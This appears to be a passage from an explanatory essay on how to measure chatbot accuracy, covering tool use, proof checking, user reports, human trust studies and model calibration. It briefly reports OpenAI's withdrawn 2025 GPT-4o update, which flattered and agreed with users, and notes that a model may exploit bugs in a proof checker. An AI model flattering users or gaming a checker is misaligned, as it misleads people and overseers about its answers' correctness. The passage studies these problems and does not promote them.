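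A proof that software is correct can't show that its data are right. To estimate how many entries in a curated database are wrong, an auditor has to compare a random sample of them with the original records. A service like WolframAlpha relies on both software and curated data, so assessing its reliability requires both kinds of evidence.

### Adding search, calculators and code

Most chatbots now combine the two approaches. The language model generates a query or calculation, a tool runs it, and the model writes an answer from the result. This helps with tasks that software does better than prediction, such as counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A single line of code would count them correctly every time. The company's reasoning model, R1, also got it right by spelling out the word and checking each letter, in effect carrying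 out an algorithm in writing.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* compares models on four kinds of task: recalling facts from memory, answering questions with a search tool, writing long answers from a supplied document, and answering questions about images. These are its results for three models from 2025, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the other figures:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
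|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: right | 76.4% | 55.7% | 30.5% |
| Memory: wrong | 22.2% | 31.0% | 55.5% |
| Memory: abstained | 1.4% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Search: right | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Search: wrong | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Search: abstained | 4.4% | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Supplied document: accurate | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Image: accurate | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

Claude's rate of wrong answers was 56% on the memory test and 10% on the search test, but the tests use different questions, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of searching. The leaderboard's makers report only one comparison with and without search on the same questions. It used two-step questions, such as one that asks for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's husband instead of naming John Lennon. Gemini models of the time got 30% of them right without search and 38% with it.

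This is a much smaller gain than on SimpleQA Verified, where models with search get nearly perfect scores. The Gemini models were older, which may explain some of the gap. The kind of question probably matters too. A short factual question often needs one successful lookup, while questions in the FACTS search test can need several. To answer one of them, a model has to identify three boxers using only whom they beat and where they competed, then find their birth years and add them up.

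Suppose a question requires adding three boxers' birth years. A model that gets each year right 95% of the time and the addition right 95% of the time, all independently, will answer about 81% of such questions correctly. Doing the addition with a calculator that never fails raises this to about 86%. The remaining errors all come from wrong birth years, which the calculator adds without correcting.

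The model can also give the tool the wrong calculation. Suppose a saver wants to know what €10,000 will be worth after ten years at 6% interest, which the bank adds monthly. If the model writes code that adds interest once a year, the result is €17,908 instead of €18,194. The code runs without an error, and the exact-looking figure may make the mistake harder to suspect. A user who can read the code, or who sees the formula in plain words, has some chance of noticing. WolframAlpha's input interpretation also helps users check what is being calculated.

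A model can misread a source even when it has the right one. In the document test, the supplied text contains everything the model needs, so missing facts can't explain why about 30% of answers from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed. The answers were long and had to be fully supported by the document, so one unsupported claim could be enough to fail.

Searching more doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In the FACTS search test, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and got 84% right, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and got 67% right. When a search finds nothing useful, the model has to either guess or abstain, and OpenAI's researchers point out that a test without credit for abstention rewards guessing in this case too. GPT-4.1 abstained on 3.7% of the FACTS search questions and answered about 32% wrongly, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet abstained on 22% and answered 8% wrongly.

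All these models are at least a year old, and the makers of the search test removed questions that one Gemini model could answer from memory, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current chatbots handle everyday questions. The kinds of error are more likely to last than the percentages. Search can supply a rare or recent fact, and a calculator can prevent arithmetic slips, but the model still has to choose the query and interpret the result, and both of those steps are learned.

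### Outputs that come with a check

For some tasks, a model can produce an answer together with a proof, and a separate program can check the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates in these cases, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The failed attempts take time and money, but a model that fails 99 times out of 100 can still be useful because the user sees only the attempt that passed.

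This works only if the checker almost never accepts a false proof, which for an AI judge would be called extremely high specificity. If a checker accepted one false proof in 10,000 at random, the chance of at least one passing in 10,000 false attempts would be about 63%. A real checker's mistakes aren't random, but a model that tries many routes to an accepted proof may find a bug that human users never ran into. Kumar's false proof shows that this risk is real and is a good reason to run several independent checkers.

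The largest example so far concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is far too many for people to read, so they have to rely on the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and on the statements it checked.

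Those statements grew out of fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A program that survives 100 million random inputs could still crash on one that an attacker finds by searching. Anthropic and its partner, the company Theorem, turned the tests into a stronger claim that the program will exit normally on every input below a certain size. While trying to prove this, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and fixed some of them.

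EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, and only inputs under 64 MB. They apply to a mathematical model of a program that runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux's behavior. A program that exits normally can also return the wrong answer. The proofs therefore don't show that the 123 libraries are secure or free of other bugs, and a company that uses one of them on different hardware, or through another entry point, would need further evidence.

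A correct proof can also be about the wrong statement. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* quotes one of the main theorems for a data-compression program written in Lean: for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. This is useful to someone storing their own files, but it doesn't cover what happens when the program opens a damaged file or one that an attacker made without using the compressor.

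Mathematics has the same problem, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. For example, if the code covered only exponents divisible by four, the kernel would accept a proof of a result Fermat had already proved.

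In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with such code (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its checked code covers only a corollary.

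Checking a theorem's statement is sometimes easy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days, but an expert can check the theorem's statement in minutes. The classification of finite simple groups, another recently checked theorem, is harder because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim that they have carefully checked all the important definitions.

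A machine-checked proof also doesn't establish that the accompanying text is correct. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The proof has a written version and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. Their finding doesn't undermine the kernel's check of the Lean proof, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

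Users also need to be sure that the kernel has actually checked the proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines with Lean's check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in how Lean handled pieces of text, and the kernel's logic was sound. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but the case is a reason to recheck an important proof with a separate program instead of relying on the check marks.

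As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove, as Tolmach and Klaus point out. Their company sells verification services, but the OpenAI papers support the claim. For many everyday questions, nobody can write a formal statement that settles the matter. A checker can confirm that software divided Georgia's population by its area correctly, but a person still has to find out whether both figures cover the same territory.

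## What do users' reports of accuracy measure?

People who use an AI tool every day see far more of its output than any tester does, and they ask it the questions that matter to them. Companies therefore often ask users how accurate a tool seems, or count their complaints. But to report an error, a user has to check the answer, recognise that it is wrong and decide to speak up.

Suppose an AI office assistant gives 1,000 answers and 10% of them are wrong. The staff check 30% of the answers and recognise 60% of the errors in those they check. They therefore notice errors in 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 1.8% of all answers, or 18 of the 100 wrong ones. If they report half of the errors they notice, the company hears about nine.

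Users also raise false alarms. If the staff mistake 2% of the right answers they check for errors, they will wrongly object to about five more answers, and will believe they have found 23 errors instead of 18. Write *e* for the true error rate, *c* for the share of answers that people check, *r* for the share of checked errors that they recognise, and *f* for the share of checked right answers that they take for errors. Then

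noticed rate = *c* × [*er* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

As the staff get used to the assistant, they may check only 10% of its answers. They will then notice about 8 supposed errors per 1,000 answers instead of 23, so the assistant will seem to have improved by two thirds even though its error rate is still 10%. If its error rate had doubled to 20%, they would still notice only about 14.

Nobody can calculate the true error rate from the rate users notice without knowing what share of answers users check, what share of the errors in those answers they recognise, and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose users find errors in 2% of answers and raise no false alarms. The true error rate is about 3% if they check 80% of answers and recognise 90% of the errors in them, but 11% if they check 30% and recognise 60%. If they check 10% and recognise 30%, it is 67%.

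Some checks are also too shallow to catch many errors. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026) describes interviews by Northwestern University researchers with 20 people who use AI to find news. Participants looked through the citations for outlets they trusted, such as CNN, and took those names as a sign that the answer was right, often without clicking on the links. Checking only the names can't reveal that an answer misstates its source. The interviewees knew that the answers weren't perfect and accepted this because the tools were convenient, so continued use of a tool isn't evidence that its users find it accurate. For high-stakes stories, they went to established outlets. Twenty interviews can't show how common these habits are.

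### Can people tell which answers are wrong?

The formula assumes that people check right and wrong answers equally often. If wrong answers looked suspicious, users could catch most errors with only a few checks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can judge an answer from the way the model explains it.

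The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers. Some got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' accuracy and with the probability, hidden from participants, that each model had assigned to its answer.

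To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands of similar confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of estimates in a band and *N* is the total. For example, the calibration error would be 15 points if people were 90% confident in half of the answers, 60% of which were right, and 50% confident in the other half, 50% of which were right. The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random estimates would give 50%.

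These are the results when participants saw the models' ordinary explanations:

| | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, model | Discrimination, people | Discrimination, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 26 points | 10 points | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 29 points | 15 points | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 17 points | 14 points | 59% | 78% |

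On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly overconfident in the models. This may be partly because the researchers included more low-confidence questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who had learned to expect 85% accuracy would look overconfident on the harder set.

The discrimination figures are harder to dismiss, because lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't change which answers people trusted more. If people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, checking only the answers that look odd will catch few more errors than checking the same number at random. The researchers told participants not to look up the trivia answers, so the study measures how well people judge answers they haven't checked, which may be most answers in everyday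 use.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths for the same answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, although the answer was no more likely to be right. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones either: their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a few words about how sure the model was. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. A company could therefore raise its chatbot's user ratings by making the explanations longer or more assertive, without correcting any errors.

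Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, participants judged medium-length AI responses more accurately than short ones, while long responses gave no comparable benefit. Participants did much better when the AI was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, though the match was better on census data than on data about students. These results don't contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues, who measured how much people trusted an AI's answers rather than how well they did with its help. The exact gaps found with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 may not apply to current chatbots.

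### Does knowing the subject help?

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 interviews about ChatGPT. Most participants said they could assess its accuracy when they knew the subject, while others said they relied on outside checks. This is plausible, but it is itself a self-report. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% with those who rated it lower. For GPT-3.5, discrimination (the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones) was 60% in the first group and 58% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

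Few participants were experts in the exam subjects, and real experts might do much better. People's opinions of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for testing it, so a company may gain little by sorting its user feedback by self-declared expertise.

Users with limited knowledge also raise false alarms. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by never disagreeing.

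### Following a wrong answer

People may stop working on a question themselves once an AI has given them an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven problems that each have an obvious but wrong answer. About two thirds of the participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each problem.

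Shaw and Nave report that people without an AI assistant got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. People who consulted the assistant rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones.

If users rejected a chatbot's answers at these rates and 10% of its answers were wrong, they would reject about 2.0% of all answers because they were wrong and 6.6% by mistake. The total of 8.6% would be close to the true error rate, but only by coincidence, because about three quarters of the rejected answers would be correct. The rates would be different for ordinary questions, since these problems were designed to mislead, but a user-reported error rate can be nearly right even when most of the answers users reject are correct.

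Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. If the two kinds of problem were equally common, it raised their average accuracy by 5 points, to about 51%, so confidence rose more than twice as much as accuracy.

In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for right answers and told them after each problem whether their answer was correct. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that the payments and feedback made people far more likely to override wrong advice. But according to Shaw and Nave, wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Everyday users rarely get such feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension rule may not learn for years that the answer was wrong, and may then blame something else.

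People with an AI answer in front of them are also less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. One of their five experiments also measured confidence. These are its results for people with no money at stake:

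| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Even when people won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, those with AI got 17% right, compared with 33% for those without it. In another experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

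A survey that asks users how sure they are of their answers could be badly misleading on questions that the AI gets wrong. If a company had asked this of both groups in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, the group that gave far fewer right answers would have looked much better informed. The study used questions picked because the AI would get them wrong, so its figures don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in normal use.

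### What satisfaction ratings reward

Many chatbots ask users to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rating records whether someone liked the answer, and people may like an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a late tax return carries no penalty. They may give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because it contradicts them, and a thumbs-up to a false one that confirms their view. The false answer then counts as a success, whereas an error that is simply missed only lowers the count of errors.

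In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Small-scale trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trials.

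The ratings may have accurately measured what users liked. They are misleading when a company presents a 95% satisfaction rate as if it meant that 95% of the answers were right.

### Impressions formed over months

Surveys often ask people to sum up weeks or months of use in one number. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known test of such impressions. The test measured speed, not accuracy, so it is evidence only about how well people judge a tool's effect on their work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had sixteen experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI.

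The developers expected AI to cut the time for a task by 24%. After the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting an average saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

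The developers recorded their own working time, so the measured result and the mistaken estimate both relied on self-reports. For the measured result, they recorded the time for each task after finishing it, and the researchers compared tasks done with and without AI. For the overall estimate, the developers had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. They were fairly good at the simpler judgement of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, even though they misjudged how AI affected those times.

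Poor memory may explain part of the developers' mistake, but their estimate after the trial was very close to their forecast before it, so they may have kept believing what they had expected to find. Someone who estimates a chatbot's accuracy from memory faces a similar problem, because they may remember one embarrassing mistake in detail, or dozens of useful answers that they never checked.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers who expected the most from AI refused to join a trial that would have made them do half their tasks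 without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without it.

### Who answers, and who has left

Enthusiasts stayed away from METR's second trial, but they may be more likely than other users to answer a survey. Suppose a company emails 10,000 users, half of whom are happy with its tool. If 3% of the happy users and 1% of the others reply, the company gets 150 happy replies and 50 unhappy ones. So 75% of respondents are happy, compared with 50% of the people emailed. Emailing more people at the same response rates would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would stay near 75%.

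METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work rather than its speed, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and had corrected for it, though their work may also differ.

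Most respondents' answers to the different questions were reasonably consistent. That rules out careless clicking, but someone can consistently overestimate the benefit of AI. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at published work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

Ratings inside a product come only from people who still use it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 51% don't use AI chatbots. Of these non-users, 45% said a major reason was that they distrust the accuracy of chatbots' information. They make up about 23% of all adults, and chatbots' in-product ratings leave them out. Some have probably never tried a chatbot, so their distrust doesn't measure accuracy either.

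A tool can look more accurate over time because users who see many errors stop using it. Suppose 600 users ask mostly easy questions and see an error rate of 2%, while 400 ask harder ones and see 20%. If everyone asks equally often, the overall rate is 9.2%. If half of the second group stop using the tool, the rate falls to 6.5% even though the tool hasn't changed.

In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots helped how informed they were, and 10% said that chatbots hurt it. These figures show what users think, but they can't establish whether what users learned was accurate, because a person who has learned something false from a chatbot and hasn't found out will also feel better informed.

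### Incident reports without a count of uses

Hospitals, regulators and newspapers collect reports of individual AI failures. If each report describes a real and separate error, their number is

reports = uses × true error rate × share noticed × share reported

A rise in error reports may only mean that people are using a tool more. Counting uses would test that explanation but not others. Suppose error reports about a hospital's transcription tool rise from 20 to 40 in a year while its use stays the same. The tool may be making twice as many errors, doctors may be looking more carefully, or the hospital may have added a button that makes reporting easier. To find the error rate, the hospital would also need to know what share of errors are reported.

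A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. The upper limit of about 0.3% after 1,000 answers without an error holds only if someone reliably checks every answer. In the office example, staff noticed 18% of the errors and reported half of those, so only 9% of errors led to a report. At that rate, zero reports from 1,000 uses would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.3% (0.3% / 0.09). If only 1% of errors led to a report, the limit would be about 30%.

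Incident reports can still prove that a kind of failure happens. If a transcription tool is confirmed to have invented a drug dose even once, the claim that it never does so is false. Because such an error could kill someone, a hospital using the tool would be right to act on that case before anyone has measured the error rate.

### How users can measure a valid rate

The best reason to collect user reports is that they reveal problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's release checks for the GPT-4o update didn't test for excessive agreement, and public complaints made the problem obvious. The man who asked Google about Hulk Hogan's death found a failure that a fixed set of old trivia questions couldn't have revealed. METR also defends surveys as a cheap way to collect information that would otherwise be very hard to get. These are good reasons to collect and read reports, but they don't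 justify treating the number of complaints divided by the number of answers as an error rate.

Users can measure a valid error rate if they are experts, check a random sample of their own cases and keep count. Suppose a tax firm's AI assistant gives 10,000 answers in three months. The firm has to define what counts as an error, for example any statement that would lead to a wrong payment or a missed deadline. A program then picks 400 answers at random from the complete log, because advisers would tend to pick the ones they remembered. The log has to include answers that staff ignored or deleted, because those probably contain more errors than the rest.

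Next, an adviser who didn't handle the original case works out each answer from the tax rules before seeing the assistant's answer, then compares the two. This takes longer than checking the assistant's answer for faults, but the experiments on wrong advice suggest that people who see an answer first often accept it. At ten minutes per case, 400 cases take about 67 hours.

If the advisers find 32 errors, the measured error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 11%. They also have to settle the difficult cases. If they left another 40 answers undecided, the share of errors in the sample could be anywhere from 8% to 18%, before allowing for sampling error.

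Experts miss errors as well, and the firm can estimate how many. It could mix 50 answers with known errors into the sample, ideally real mistakes from earlier work, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. If the advisers catch 45 of them, they recognise about 90% of errors, though with only 50 cases the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Assuming that they raise no false alarms, the corrected error rate is 8% / 0.9, or about 8.9%. A second adviser could check for false alarms by reviewing some of the answers marked wrong. The firm has to remove the planted answers before anyone relies on them. The result applies only to this firm's questions and to this version of the assistant.

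A translator who uses a chatbot to look up technical terms could estimate the chatbot's error rate by picking 50 past answers at random and checking each against a specialist dictionary. If five are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 4% and 21%. The range is wide, but it would be enough to correct a translator who had believed the rate was 1%.

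## Can a model report its own accuracy?

A translator needs hours to check 50 terms against a specialist dictionary. A chatbot can attach a confidence level to every answer in seconds. If those levels were accurate, the translator would only have to look up the doubtful terms. The levels' accuracy depends partly on how they are produced.

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The model then writes "90%" or "fairly sure", and this *stated confidence* is generated text like the rest of the answer. A developer can also read the probability that the model assigned to an answer while generating it, for example 70% for option B in a multiple-choice test and 20% for option C. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see those probabilities, but they can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree.

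Each of these signals has a weakness. Agreement can't reveal an error the model makes every time. The probability of a longer answer also depends on its wording, because a model may split probability between two phrasings of the same fact. A model can state its confidence on any question, but that confidence need not match either of the other signals.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and states a confidence of 95%, 80% or 40% each time:

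| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
| 40% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 15 points |

The calibration error, the weighted average of these gaps, is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.5 points.

Another model states 80% confidence every time and also gets 80 of the 100 questions right. Its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the 20 wrong answers. A user with time to check 20 answers from the model in the table would pick the ones at 40% and find 9 errors. With the model that always states 80%, the user would have to pick at random and would find 4 errors on average.

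Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measures this difference. It can be scored as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores 70%, while the model that always states 80% confidence scores 50%, no better than if its confidence were random.

The *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c*, as a fraction, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

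Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% adds 0.90 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 40% adds only 0.16. If every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = Σ (*n*_b/*N*)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ (*n*_b/*N*) accuracy_b(1 − accuracy_b)

The first part is zero for a calibrated model. The second is small when each group is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. For the table, the parts are 0.006 and 0.142, which add up to a Brier score of 0.148. The model that always states 80% scores 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, so its calibration error is better but its Brier score is worse.

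All three measures can mislead on their own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration error depends on how testers group the answers, and that discrimination doesn't change if a model inflates all its confidence levels equally. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more questions right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

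### How well do recent models do?

Developers' own reports provide little evidence on this question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI had earlier published calibration results for GPT-4.

Some outside researchers have tested newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, wrote a set of fictional financial documents and 41 questions that each require several linked look-ups. Each model answered every question three times and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was given only the relevant documents, it rated its confidence at 90 or higher for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right.

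Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated, with an error of about 5 points using Sánchez's four bands, against nearly 16 for GPT-5.6-sol. It was right on 95% of the 97 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of the 20 with confidence in the eighties. Eight of its 13 errors were among the 26 answers below 90% confidence, so a user could have found most of the errors by checking about a fifth of the answers. A user choosing between the two models by average stated confidence would have picked GPT-5.6-sol, at 98% against 92%, although it gave fewer right answers.

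The test is small, and its grader rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A fuller list of accepted formats would have reversed 46 verdicts (about 3%) across all six models and both versions of the test. Those grading errors probably explain only part of the gap for GPT-5.6-sol.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were about physical situations or arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

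The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wasn't the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because its Brier score and that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. A comparison with constant confidence is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of answers right, and stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a worse score of 0.143, so its confidence did carry information. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got fewer right, 70.5%, but scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for constant confidence. This larger improvement shows that the volunteer was better than the model at recognising which answers were doubtful.

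A model's calibration also varies with its confidence. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 12 points on a task of filling gaps in proofs. At the highest of five confidence levels, the error was under 1 point for GPT-5.2 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1. These last two figures matter more to someone who plans to accept only the most confident answers.

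### What moves a model's stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence only estimated whether an answer was right, it wouldn't depend on who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six freely available models and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They presented each of a question's four options in turn, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be right.

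The models' confidence in an answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when it was presented as their own. When they had to choose a phrase such as "very high" instead of a percentage, the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers presented as the model's own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

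A user can apply this by pasting an answer into a new message as if someone else had written it. That improved calibration, but the model's confidence in the four options still added up to at least 135%. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that older models were also less overconfident when asked how many of ten questions they could answer, without having to answer them. On expert-level physics, this cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 43 to 21 points.

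Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. OpenAI's researchers had given a theoretical reason to expect base models to be calibrated, and the measurements by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit it. Calibration error, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, averaged 6 points for the six base models and 22 points for the chatbot versions, although the chatbots were more accurate (73% versus 68%).

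*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence may reflect whether it will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model either committed to its answer or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 16 points of discrimination.

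A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict whether it answers. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could explain. In four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, the remaining part still predicted whether the model committed to an answer, with a typical discrimination of 64%, but predicted correctness no better than chance. For these models, stated confidence seems to partly reflect a readiness to stand by an answer. In reasoning models, the final answer's probability was a less reliable measure, and stated confidence often predicted correctness better.

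### Asking a model about its habits

A buyer might ask a model how often it makes mistakes in chemistry, or how often it gives up a right answer when a user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such self-descriptions with measured behaviour. The study used nine models and nine tests, which covered subjects such as bias, lying under pressure and capability. Three of the models were run both with and without reasoning. Each model had to predict how often it would show the tested behaviour in different situations.

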